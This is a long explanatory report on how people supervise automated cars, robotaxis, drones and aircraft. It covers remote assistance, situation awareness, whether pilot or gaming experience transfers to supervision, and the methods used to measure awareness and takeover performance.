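# Novice and Expert Supervisors of Autonomous Vehicles and Aircraft: Awareness, Explanations, Displays and Training

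## What a person supervising an autonomous vehicle or aircraft has to do

Software can now drive cars and trucks and fly aircraft, but people still supervise it. A driver sits behind the wheel of a car that keeps itself in its lane. An office worker advises a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver) on how to get past a blocked street. A drone operator draws a route on a map and watches the aircraft fly it, and airline pilots spend most of a flight managing an autopilot. Engineers call this supervisory control. The person directs the machine through goals, approvals or waypoints (points on a map that the machine must pass), and the automation does the moment-to-moment steering. The word "operator" covers all of these people, whether they are on board or remote.

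Researchers and industry agree that current automated driving systems cannot handle every traffic situation a human driver can, according to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). Designers therefore specify the conditions in which a system may drive, called its "operational design domain", and a person helps in situations outside them.

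### The steps of supervision

When a drone inspects a power line, for example, the operator first sets the goal by entering waypoints, a height, and an instruction for what the drone should do if the radio link drops. The operator then monitors the drone's position, battery, link strength and camera picture. If the display shows the drone flying more slowly than planned, the operator has to notice this and work out whether the cause is a headwind, a weak motor, a faulty sensor or something else. Once the cause is reasonably clear, the operator decides whether to act. Leaving the drone alone is often the right choice, but the operator may need to change the plan, for instance by deleting the last two waypoints. The operator then hands control back, which means checking that the drone has accepted the new route before resuming monitoring.

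Psychologists often divide this sequence into fewer steps. Shi and colleagues use three steps (sensing, planning and acting), simplifying a four-stage model of human information processing that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The finer division is worth keeping when comparing novices and experts, because a person can be good at one step and poor at the next. For example, someone with thirty years of driving experience may spot a hazard early and still misjudge what the automation is about to do.

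### Six jobs

How many of these steps the person must do depends on the job. The usual scale for automation in cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no sustained automation) to Level 5 (automation that can drive anywhere).

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and correct the car's mistakes, whether or not it gives a warning. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* points out that Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as private owners used it in early 2026, required this constant supervision despite its name. At Level 3, the car does all the driving within its permitted conditions and the driver may look away, but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. The time budget is the time between that signal and the point when the automation can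 no longer cope. At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, because the automation can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Robotaxis work this way, and their operators work remotely.

Under SAE's definitions, those distant operators are either remote assistants or remote drivers. A remote assistant supplies information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by how the vehicle's software processes what the person sends. The software uses advice as one more input while it continues driving, and may not follow it. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has published a video in which one of its cars delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

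Companies differ in how much direct control they give remote staff. In response to questions that Senator Markey sent to seven firms, the truck company Aurora (2026) said that it does not allow remote driving and that its trucks accept no remote steering or braking. Tesla replied that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo described a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though nobody had used it outside training by February 2026.

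A remote driver, unlike a remote adviser, depends on an up-to-date picture from second to second. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and it found average one-way lags from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. Nobody has established what lag makes remote advice dangerous.

The operator of a drone that follows waypoints rarely steers it by hand and knows the situation only through a map, some readings and a camera with a narrow view. The pilot of a highly automated aircraft programs the route, selects autopilot modes and cross-checks the instruments, often for hours, but may have to fly by hand immediately if the autopilot disconnects.

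| Job | Who steers from moment to moment | How a problem reaches the person |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver | The car, with the driver ready to override | Through continuous watching; there may be no alert |
| Level 3 driver | The car, until a takeover request | Through an alert that interrupts some other activity |
| Remote assistant | The vehicle, throughout | Cold, through a request from a vehicle the assistant was not watching |
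| Remote driver | The person, for as long as the episode lasts | Cold if on call; through watching if assigned to one vehicle |
| Drone operator | The drone | Through continuous watching, sometimes of several drones |
| Pilot | The autopilot for most of the flight | Through continuous watching, with long quiet stretches |

A supervisor may have to take up a problem without having seen how it arose. Waymo's remote assistants do this routinely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles but respond to requests from the cars. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to take the next request from another car. Zoox, another robotaxi firm, told Senator Markey that its staff do monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Design can make the supervisor's task easier.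 Motional's cars, for example, come to a safe stop before requesting help, then send the agent some context and a proposed plan to approve or replace.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, has described an exchange of this kind that went wrong in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and nobody crashed. It is unclear from the exchange alone whether the agent misread the picture, saw too little of it or made a slip. But the car acted on the answer, and Markey's office reasonably counts that as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software would disregard dangerous advice.

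A supervisor may also have to take on new tasks without notice. The NTSB reports that after another Waymo car struck a student on foot, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Skill at answering yes-or-no prompts would not prepare someone to make that call.

### Situation awareness

An operator needs a current picture of events to make good decisions, whether they have been watching for an hour or arrived two seconds ago. Researchers call this picture situation awareness (SA), and many use a model that Mica Endsley published in 1995. The model has three levels: perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. These are unrelated to SAE's levels of driving automation.

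When a Level 2 car approaches roadworks, the driver has to perceive the cones, the brake lights ahead and the van in the mirror. The driver also has to understand that the lane is closing and that the car is following painted lines that run straight into the cones. And the driver has to predict that the car will reach the cones in a few seconds, and that by then the van will be alongside, leaving no gap for changing lanes.

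The operator of the drone over the power line perceives a low ground speed and a battery at 40 per cent. They connect the two and understand that a headwind is making the drone use more charge per kilometre than planned. The operator can then predict that the drone will reach its last waypoint without enough charge to fly home.

Both examples require awareness of the world outside and of the automation. A supervisor has to keep track of which lines the car is following, and ordinary driving gives no practice at this because a driver steering by hand doesn't need to. This is one reason skill at an activity may not fully carry over to supervising its automation. Researchers measure situation awareness mainly by pausing a simulation to ask operators factual questions, or by having operators rate their own awareness.

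### Falling out of the loop

Driving by hand maintains situation awareness (SA) with little extra effort, because each small correction gives the driver feedback about the road and the vehicle. When automation takes over the steering, that feedback stops. The driver's attention drifts to a phone, a conversation or another screen, and the vehicle may change speed, lane or operating mode without the driver noticing. An operator who has lost track of the situation or the automation is out of the loop. If a request then arrives, the operator has to stop the other activity, find the relevant displays and work out what is happening before making a sound decision.

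A team at Newcastle University timed this on a 40-tonne electric truck carrying goods to and from a Nissan plant in north-east England (*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles*, 2024). The truck drove itself along most of the route. At certain points it needed a "go" or "no go" from a remote driver, and on some stretches it could stop and pass the driving to that person over a 5G link. A safety driver stayed on board. In one condition the remote drivers watched the truck's progress constantly, and in the other they read from a hand-held tablet until a request came.

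Drivers who had been watching made their first response, a hand movement or a word, after 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 seconds for drivers who had been reading. Counted from the same starting point, the time to a decision was 6.1 seconds for those watching and 10.3 seconds for those reading. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the watching drivers took long looks at the road ahead, while the reading drivers divided their gaze between the monitors and the tablet.

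The Newcastle team attributes the delays to reduced situation awareness and divided attention, though it did not test situation awareness directly. On average, the watchers took about 3.2 seconds to get from first response to decision and the readers only about 2.1, so the whole delay built up before the first movement. Some of it was physical, as the team acknowledges, because the drivers had to put the tablet down. Some may have been reorientation, since a person can study the screens before moving a hand. The results are therefore fair evidence that an occupied operator starts late, but weak evidence that the operator then thinks more slowly.

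The paper does not give the number of participants and says that few trained remote drivers were available, so its exact timings deserve little weight. It also did not compare novices with experts. The truck stopped before any handover, so a late start mostly caused delay. A Level 3 car, however, keeps moving while its driver reorients, and at 100 km/h it would travel nearly 150 metres in the extra 5.3 seconds before the first response.

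### The scale of the work

Remote assistance also changes how many vehicles one person can serve. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio is calculated from those two figures, as Waymo told Senator Markey that its own operator-to-vehicle ratios are confidential. Requests go to any agent who is free and certified to handle them, so no agent is responsible for a particular set of 43 cars. Each week the cars travel over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides, or about 340 miles and 34 rides for every hour an agent spends on duty.

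The fleet had grown to about 4,000 vehicles by October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. No newer count of agents seems to be public, so nobody outside the company can update the ratio of 43, which dates from February. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially and expects them to keep falling.

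The number of vehicles per agent is a poor measure of how hard the job is, because workload also depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each request takes. At thirty seconds per request, an agent responsible for 43 cars would be busy for the whole shift if each car sent about three requests an hour, but idle most of the time if each sent one a day. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to reality, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often interventions occur. Waymo says that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

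A shared pool of agents also depends on the cars not all needing help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday alone, and so many requests came close together that a backlog formed. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

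Companies hiring for these jobs make different guesses about who will do them well. Tesla looks for people with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience, while May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, prefers people who have worked with autonomous vehicles. These choices raise two questions. The first is whether experience makes someone a better supervisor and, if so, what kind of experience. The second is whether novices and experts should get different explanations, displays and alerts.

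## Which kinds of experience make someone an expert

Tesla prefers to hire people with road experience, on the assumption that it carries over to supervision, while May Mobility prefers people with experience of the automation. Both companies could fairly call their recruits experienced, even though the two groups might have almost no experience in common.

Researchers use "expert" loosely. It can mean someone with experience in the domain, with the system or with the interface, or someone with technical knowledge of AI and robotics.

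Domain experience is practice in the underlying activity, such as driving or flying by hand. A driver with plenty of it knows without thinking how far a car slides on a wet road. System experience is practice with the particular automation the person supervises, including how it usually behaves and how it fails. After a year with one model of car, an owner may know that it hesitates at a certain kind of junction, which ordinary driving would not have taught them. Interface experience is practice with the screens, controls and alerts. An operator who has it can find the battery reading at a glance and tell a warning tone from a routine one.

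A person can get technical knowledge of AI or robotics from study alone. This includes how such machines work in general, such as why a camera fails to detect lane markings in low sun, but not how a particular vehicle behaves on a particular road.

System experience goes out of date faster than driving experience. A software update can change how a car behaves and make what a driver learned last month misleading, without affecting the driver's feel for a wet road. When a system is new enough, nobody has experience with it. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* studied people supervising a swarm of drones, but the system was experimental and had no expert operators. The participants were instead 22 men aged 22 to 30 with the same science diploma and a good deal of gaming experience, chosen because future operators might resemble them.

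### Stand-ins for experience

Age, years of service and licences are easier to record than experience, but each can be a misleading measure of it. Age is the weakest measure of the three. *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) compared gamers with pilots as supervisors of a simulated drone. The gamers averaged 22 years old and the professional pilots 46, so a difference between these groups could come from flying, gaming or the 24-year age gap.

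Years of service are more informative, but they don't measure what an operator encountered in that time. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes eight military drone operators, aged 25 to 30, as highly experienced because they had four to eight years in the job, which is probably fair. But an operator can work for five years without seeing the automation fail, while someone testing an unreliable prototype may see it fail every week.

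A licence shows that its holder once met a standard for driving or flying, but it is not evidence of skill with automation that the licence test did not cover. People's confidence in their own decisions can grow with experience while their accuracy stays the same.

Measured performance cannot define expertise in a study that uses experience to explain performance. Researchers who label the highest scorers experts and then report that experts score higher learn nothing about experience.

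### Four people who might pass for experts

An airline captain or a skilled video gamer might start work at a drone station. A taxi driver might get a new Level 3 car, and a robotics engineer who does not drive might take a job as a remote assistant for robotaxis.

| Person | Domain experience | System experience | Interface experience | Technical knowledge of AI or robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
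| Airline captain | Extensive, in a different kind of aircraft | None with this drone; years with airliner autopilots | Partial: knows the flight instruments, not the map controls | Knows aircraft systems, not necessarily AI |
| Taxi driver | Extensive | None | Partial: knows the wheel and pedals, not the takeover alerts | Usually none |
| Video gamer | None | None | Partial, from similar screens and controllers | Usually none |
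| Robotics engineer | None | None, unless the engineer worked on this vehicle | None with the operator's screens | Extensive |

An airline captain new to supervising a drone will understand at once why flying into a headwind is draining its battery, and will know how to talk to air traffic control. But the captain will not know what the drone does when its radio link drops, and cannot feel the vibration that would give early warning in a cockpit. Years of using an airliner's autopilot should help, because the captain is used to checking which mode the automation is in. That experience could also mislead the captain if the drone has modes with familiar names that behave differently.

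A taxi driver who takes over from an autonomous car will probably judge gaps in traffic well, but driving a taxi does not teach which situations the car cannot handle or how much time usually remains when the takeover alert sounds. A gamer may easily follow several moving objects on a screen but know nothing about restricted airspace.

An engineer can guess that a car hesitating beside a reflective lorry has misinterpreted its sensor data, but might not know that traffic must wait for a school bus with its stop arms out.

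None of the four has practice with the machine in front of them, although a study could classify each of them as an expert. Many participants in research on who makes a good drone operator also lack this practice. Those studies recruit pilots, gamers and people who are neither, and several exclude anyone who has operated a drone before. They can show how much of a skill carries over from one activity to another, which psychologists call transfer, but not what a practised drone supervisor knows.

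### What carries over from flying

*A Study of Human-Machine Interface (HMI) Learnability for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Haritos, 2017) found an advantage for experienced pilots, though the results were odd in one respect. Forty-five students at an American aeronautical university used a simulated control station for a large, long-endurance drone. Fifteen had never flown, fifteen held a private pilot's certificate and fifteen a commercial one. None had operated a drone of this class. After ten minutes of instruction and ten of free practice, each student tried three times to reprogram a flight task.

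| Group | Completed the first attempt | Completed the third attempt | Mean errors, third attempt | Mean time, third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flying experience | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 3.2 | 70 seconds |
| Private pilots | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 9.5 | 94 seconds |
| Commercial pilots | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2.4 | 56 seconds |

By the third attempt, the commercial pilots were well ahead of the private pilots, the only statistically significant difference in completion between groups. The private pilots also did worse than the people who had never flown, though with groups this small that gap may be due to chance. If skill with drones simply increased with flight hours, the private pilots should have placed between the other two groups. A little flying may have given them habits that do not suit the station, or the groups may have differed in some other way, since students were not randomly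 assigned to them. Commercial pilots are also people who persisted and passed harder tests, so selection may explain part of their lead.

Haritos also timed an expert, who took about 35 seconds on average to do the task. All three groups were significantly slower than that, even on their third attempt. The commercial pilots took 21 seconds longer than the expert, which roughly indicates how much their flying experience left them to learn. The expert's practice with the station probably explains most of that difference.

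In an experiment by Williams (2012), which Haritos summarises, sixteen pilots and sixteen non-pilots, all new to drones, flew a simulated one. More of the pilots corrected a drift in heading before the display showed it, and they kept closer to the planned path, so a pilot's ability to notice drift seems to carry over to a control station. Flying experience did not make up for a lack of sound, however. When an engine failed, both pilots and non-pilots were more likely to take over five seconds to respond if they had only a visual display than if they also had sound.

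The question matters to the US Navy because it has often used trained pilots to operate its larger drones. *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014) compared the attributes that Navy specialists rated as important for drone operators and for student pilots. Of the 42 that were important for drone operators, 38 were also important for student pilots.

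The 90 per cent overlap is weaker evidence for recruiting pilots than it seems, because the shared attributes include dependability, listening, self-discipline and time management, which a good nurse also has. The attributes that mattered only for pilots are closer to what most people mean by flying skill: hand-eye coordination, depth perception, manual dexterity and the coordination of several limbs. A drone station with point-and-click controls doesn't use these skills. The ratings are also opinions about what matters, and the comparison did not measure anyone's performance.

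Teaching pilots flying skills they don't use on a drone is expensive. Pagan and colleagues estimated that training a Navy pilot cost about $1 million, before any instruction on the drone. Training an operator for the Shadow, a smaller drone whose crews need no aviation background, took ten weeks and cost about $347,000.

They also point out that the Predator, a large drone flown by trained pilots, had more accidents involving human factors than the Shadow, and suggest that the pilots' cockpit habits may be partly to blame. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two drones differ in size, controls and missions as well as in who operates them.

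### What carries over from gaming

In a 2015 experiment, 101 people each spent an hour supervising several simulated drones, reviewing images and authorising weapon releases. The researchers varied the workload and how much the automation did on its own. People with more gaming expertise did better on one demanding part of the surveillance work. They were also more engaged, less distressed and less worried, and they trusted the automation more when conditions were demanding. Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues report a similar link in simulated search-and-rescue missions (*Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload*, 2022).

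Whether the gamers' extra trust was good depends on how often the automation was right, because trusting it under pressure saves effort for other work but also lets its mistakes through. The surveillance result is encouraging, but it covers only one part of the job.

In the 2015 experiment, women did no worse than men once the researchers took gaming experience into account. So if male applicants outscore female applicants on a drone simulator, the difference may come from hours spent playing games.

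However, Devlin and Riggs (2018) found no difference between gamers and non-gamers as workload changed in a drone supervision task, according to *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency* (Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues, 2025). Participants managed up to 16 simulated drones, and the workload changed either gradually or suddenly.

In their own experiment, Ramallo-Luna and colleagues compared 22 gamers with 29 non-gamers, none of whom had handled a drone. They used a radio controller to steer a simulated quadcopter by hand through 24 exercises in hovering, moving and landing. The gamers did clearly better, finishing sooner, making fewer errors and reporting a lower workload. Experience with game controllers helps with this kind of steering, so the result is good evidence about flying a small drone but weak evidence about supervising one that flies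 itself.

The same limit applies to a 2024 experiment in which 62 student pilots, all new to drones, flew a simulated one around a racing course. The experimenters occasionally froze the screen and asked about the course, the gates ahead and the time left. The 31 students who regularly played action games answered an average of 3.7 of the six questions correctly, compared with 2.8 for the 31 who rarely played any games. The gamers also took about half as long to answer the questions they got right. Total flying hours had no significant effect on how quickly the students answered.

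More of the gamers finished the course, but the two groups crashed about equally often during the questions. None of the ten women finished, and seven of them were in the non-gaming group, so the gap in completion may partly reflect the groups' gender mix.

All these comparisons are between people who already play video games and people who do not. Playing may sharpen attention, or people with sharp attention may enjoy playing more. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who proposes to train operators with video games, but not to an employer choosing between two applicants.

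### Did gamers beat the pilots?

In 2017, the press covered an experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues that compared gamers with pilots. The London Economic reported that gamers "outperformed qualified pilots" in a series of risky tasks. General Aviation News' *Do gamers make better drone pilots?* (2017) opened with the claim that gamers could make better drone pilots than general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military.

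Sixty people took part in the study, fifteen from each of four groups: gamers, private pilots, professional pilots, and people who neither flew aircraft nor played video games. They watched a 33-minute recording of a simulated drone carrying cargo from Liverpool to Blackpool. The recording stopped at 21 points, seven at each of three levels of danger, and each time participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses. These always included leaving the automation in control and taking over by hand. Two drone pilots had verified the best response for each stop in advance. Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 10.

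To see whether confidence matched accuracy, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two for each person. A score near 1 means the person was reliably more confident when right than when wrong, and a score of 0 means confidence and correctness were unrelated.

| Group | Correct decisions out of 21 | Mean confidence per decision | Correlation, all decisions | Correlation, high danger only |
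|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gamers nor pilots | 13.5 | 7.0 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Gamers | 14.8 | 8.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Private pilots | 15.2 | 7.6 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Professional pilots | 15.7 | 8.6 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The gamers made slightly fewer correct decisions than either group of pilots. The differences were small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that pilots were better, though with fifteen people per group it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The professional pilots and the gamers were both significantly more confident than the people with neither background, and their confidence did not differ significantly from each other's.

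The last column shows that gamers' confidence still tracked their accuracy when danger was high, while everyone else's did not. From this, Wheatcroft and colleagues conclude that gamers are the least likely to be overconfident. However, their statistical tests found no significant difference between the groups in the correlation between confidence and accuracy, and no sign that danger affected one group more than another. Each person's high-danger score comes from only seven decisions, so one answer can change it a lot. At low danger, gamers had the lowest correlation of any group, 0.21 compared with 0.57 for professional pilots.

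A correlation between confidence and accuracy also doesn't measure overconfidence, because people can be surer when they are right than when they are wrong and still be too sure overall. Comparing the averages gives only a rough check, since a rating from 1 to 10 is not a probability. The gamers got 70 per cent of decisions right with a mean confidence of 8.2 out of 10, the professional pilots 75 per cent with 8.6, and the private pilots 72 per cent with 7.6. The private pilots' confidence was closest to their accuracy, so the averages do not support the idea that gamers were the least overconfident.

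Wheatcroft and colleagues' finding that all groups were far more confident when they left the drone to its automation than when they took over also looks doubtful. The figures they compare, about 38 points and 16, appear to be totals over unequal numbers of decisions. The two figures add up almost exactly to the total for all seven decisions at each danger level, and their sizes fit five automated choices and two manual ones. If so, the apparent greater confidence in automation largely disappears, because average confidence per decision was about 7.8 for automated choices and 8.6 for manual ones at low danger, and practically equal at high danger.

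The researchers' public statements were more cautious than the headlines. The University of Liverpool announced only that gamers "could be a useful resource", and in Smithsonian magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?*, Wheatcroft said there was not enough research to be confident. The article mistakenly reports that gamers scored nearly as well as professional pilots on neuroticism, a trait on which low scores suggest calm under stress. The gamers averaged 19.7, much closer to the private pilots' 20.9 than to the professionals' 15.4.

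Researchers give different accounts of an older Air Force experiment that compared gamers with pilots (McKinley and colleagues, 2009). Pagan and colleagues report that gamers did at least as well as pilots across a series of tasks. Wheatcroft and colleagues report that the two groups were similar at controlling and landing an aircraft, and that both did better than a control group. Ramallo-Luna and colleagues emphasise that gamers were better at tracking targets and predicting motion, and a later review adds that pilots did better on a multitasking test. Most of these accounts are compatible because the experiment had several tasks, but someone who read only one could get the wrong idea of which group did better overall.

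### Choosing operators

John Fields, who manages drone training and flight operations, told Smithsonian magazine that gamers typically do better at controlling an aircraft's sensors, which at Fields's school means using a PlayStation-type controller. Fields finds that conventional pilots do better with larger drones because they understand the other aspects of flying. This is one instructor's impression, but it fits the experiments reasonably well. Gamers arrive with something like interface experience and pilots with domain experience, and the better recruit depends on which kind of experience the job uses more.

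An employer can also ignore the labels and test applicants directly. Aerospace Testing International's *US Navy to recruit drone operators using video game* describes a Navy test called StealthAdapt, which combines a game-based cognitive exam, a personality assessment and questions about the applicant's history. The Navy had been borrowing pilots from crewed aircraft, which was costly and kept them from their main duties. Such a test could find able people with no background in flying or gaming. It could also favour people who regularly play games, unless applicants get enough practice first.

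*Life After Esports* takes the case for gamers further, arguing that competitive players share key cognitive skills with pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators, such as picking out important information from clutter. These jobs do make demands similar to those of competitive gaming, which is a reason to run a trial, but the similarity doesn't show how well gamers would do the jobs.

None of the experiments above involved a road vehicle, so they don't show whether the bets by Tesla and May Mobility are right. The experiment with the flight from Liverpool to Blackpool is probably the closest parallel, because participants had to pick an answer from a short list within seconds, much as a remote assistant does. Flying and gaming experience made no detectable difference to how often they were right. However, the participants had watched the whole flight, and a remote assistant usually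 hasn't watched the whole drive. A company that employs both former ride-hailing drivers and people who have worked with autonomous vehicles could compare how well the two groups answer real requests from its cars.

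## How studies compare novices and experts

Suppose a robotaxi company found that its staff who had worked on autonomous vehicles answered the cars' requests more accurately than its former ride-hailing drivers. Practice with automation could explain the difference. But people weren't randomly assigned to these careers, so those who went to work on autonomous vehicles may already have been quicker at reading a screen.

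Almost all studies of novices and experts compare groups that already existed, because researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years as a pilot. Any other difference between the groups, which statisticians call a confounder, might therefore explain the results. Drug trials avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets the drug, which should make the two groups similar in everything else.

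### Confounders and what researchers do about them

Age often confounds these comparisons, as it did between the gamers and the much older professional pilots. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, report that situation awareness is highest among experienced, middle-aged drivers and lower among younger and older ones. Being twenty years older than the novices could therefore help or hurt an expert group.

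Selection can favour experts because people who found the work too hard have left it, while the novices still include people like them. This may have happened among Haritos's commercial pilots. Motivation can favour either group. A professional may try harder because a poor score would be embarrassing, or may not take a crude simulator seriously. Simulators suit people who are used to screens and game controllers, and they often lack cues experts rely on, such as engine noise.

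The simplest remedy is matching, in which the researcher pairs each expert with a novice of the same age and gaming habits. Matching only controls for traits the researcher recorded, and it can select unusual novices. Most 45-year-olds who have never driven have a reason, such as poor eyesight, that may affect the results.

Researchers can also record experience as a quantity, such as hours with the system, instead of dividing people into two groups. A cut-off at 100 hours would label someone with 99 hours a novice and someone with 101 an expert. Using hours keeps more information and can reveal that performance does not rise steadily with experience, as when Haritos's private pilots did worse than people who had never flown. People with more hours are still usually older, but the analysis can adjust for age if the sample includes some younger people with many hours and older people with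 few.

Researchers can randomly assign hours of practice, though not years of experience. For example, they could give twenty hours of practice to a random half of sixty novices and test everyone before and after. The other half would show how much people improve just from taking the test twice. This design gives the best evidence that practice causes improvement, but it is expensive, some participants drop out, and twenty hours of practice is far less than five years in a job.

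To test a new display, researchers can randomly assign half the novices and half the experts to use it, while the rest keep the old one. Any difference between the two halves of the novice group must then come from the display or from chance. But if novices gain more from the display than experts do, experience may not be the reason, since the novices may also be younger. A company choosing a display for its current novices may not need to know the reason, unless it wants to predict whether they will still need the display after a year of practice.

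### Measuring situation awareness

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring situation awareness. They recommend the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) as the best current practice. In SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks factual questions. In a drone study, the experimenter might ask how fast the drone was flying, whether its battery was draining faster than planned, and whether it would reach the last waypoint. The experimenter then checks the answers against what was happening in the simulation. Moens and colleagues advise at least two or three freezes per scenario, three to six minutes apart, with 10 to 15 questions at each.

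The main evidence for SAGAT is a 2021 review of 152 studies in which theory predicted a difference in situation awareness. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 per cent of them, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. Mica Endsley, who invented SAGAT, wrote the review, and Moens and colleagues acknowledge that this raises a question about its independence. The percentages probably also overstate how well SAGAT detects differences, because studies that fail to find an expected difference are harder to publish.

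A common objection is that SAGAT may measure memory instead of awareness, as Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) note in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*. Endsley's review found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory. However, Linkov and Vanžura describe an experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which experienced drivers answered more questions correctly than inexperienced ones when the screen went black, but the difference disappeared when the last image stayed on the screen.

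The experienced drivers may have remembered the scene better, or they may already have understood it while the others needed a longer look. A test with a blank screen is more realistic for a Level 3 driver taking over at speed, who has no still picture to study. A remote assistant advising a stopped car does have one, so the blank screen could exaggerate how much experience helps in that job.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks one question at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible, and records both the answer and how long it took. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of studies, and that it harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked. None of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT. Operators can also postpone a SPAM question until a quiet moment,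 so the answers may miss the times when awareness is worst. A quick answer may also reflect only experience with the interface, rather than how well the operator was keeping track of the situation.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to use because operators rate their own awareness on a questionnaire after the task. But people can't report what they failed to notice. Most studies that used both SART and a test with factual questions found no significant correlation between them. SART ratings appear to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness more highly. So if experts rate themselves higher than novices do, they may only be more confident. SART is still useful alongside a factual test because comparing the results can identify people who are confident but wrong.

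Eye trackers record where an operator looks without interrupting the task, which makes them suitable for real roads. Linkov and Vanžura report that novice drivers look lower in the scene than experienced drivers, and for longer at a time. But a person can look at something without taking it in. In the research that Moens and colleagues cover, only four of ten studies found a significant correlation between eye movements and scores on SAGAT or one of its variants. Differences in experience make glances even harder to interpret, because an operator who glances at a display only once may be an expert who needs no more, or may be complacent.

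Driving researchers also test hazard anticipation. They may stop a film just before a hazard develops and ask what happens next, or check whether a driver looks towards a place where a hazard could appear, such as the front of a parked van. These tests measure prediction, but only of hazards the researcher chose. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) argue in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* that someone could be aware of the chosen hazard but unaware of other important things, such as the route an autonomous vehicle plans to take.

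### Predicting awareness from the body

Smith and colleagues tried to predict SA from physical signals, which could eventually make questions unnecessary. Thirty-one people wore six kinds of sensor, including an eye tracker and electrodes that recorded brain activity, while they managed simplified piloting tasks for 24 minutes. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions. The researchers then built statistical models that predicted the scores from the signals.

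The predictions accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in overall situation awareness on trials that the researchers had not used to build the models. A version that used only eye movements and brain activity accounted for 48 per cent. Understanding was the hardest level to predict, and the simplest model could not predict it at all. Smith and colleagues say the information in the signals may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

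Even these figures may be too favourable. The researchers used trials from the same people to build and test the models, so the results don't show how well a model would work on someone new. They also averaged each score with the scores before and after it, so a score held back for testing could share most of its data with scores the model had already used. Only seven participants had ever flown an aircraft, so the method remains largely untested on experts.

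### Awareness and performance

Some studies skip these measures and treat good performance as a sign of good SA. This is especially risky when comparing novices with experts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an expert may perform acceptably despite poor SA, while a novice with excellent SA may perform badly from lack of experience.

Situation awareness (SA) and performance are fairly loosely linked. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means that differences in SA account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. A newer analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the relationship as moderate. A display that raises novices' SAGAT scores may therefore do little for their decisions, so studies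 need to measure both.

### Measuring takeovers

Takeover time runs from the car's takeover request to the driver's response, but researchers disagree about what counts as a response. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 studies of Level 3 takeovers. Thirty papers measured the time until the driver switched off the automation, and 25 measured the time until the driver's first manoeuvre. The review lists ten definitions of that first manoeuvre. One required the steering wheel to turn 0.25 degrees, and another required 10 degrees. Braking thresholds ranged from 0.036 to 10 per cent of the pedal's travel.

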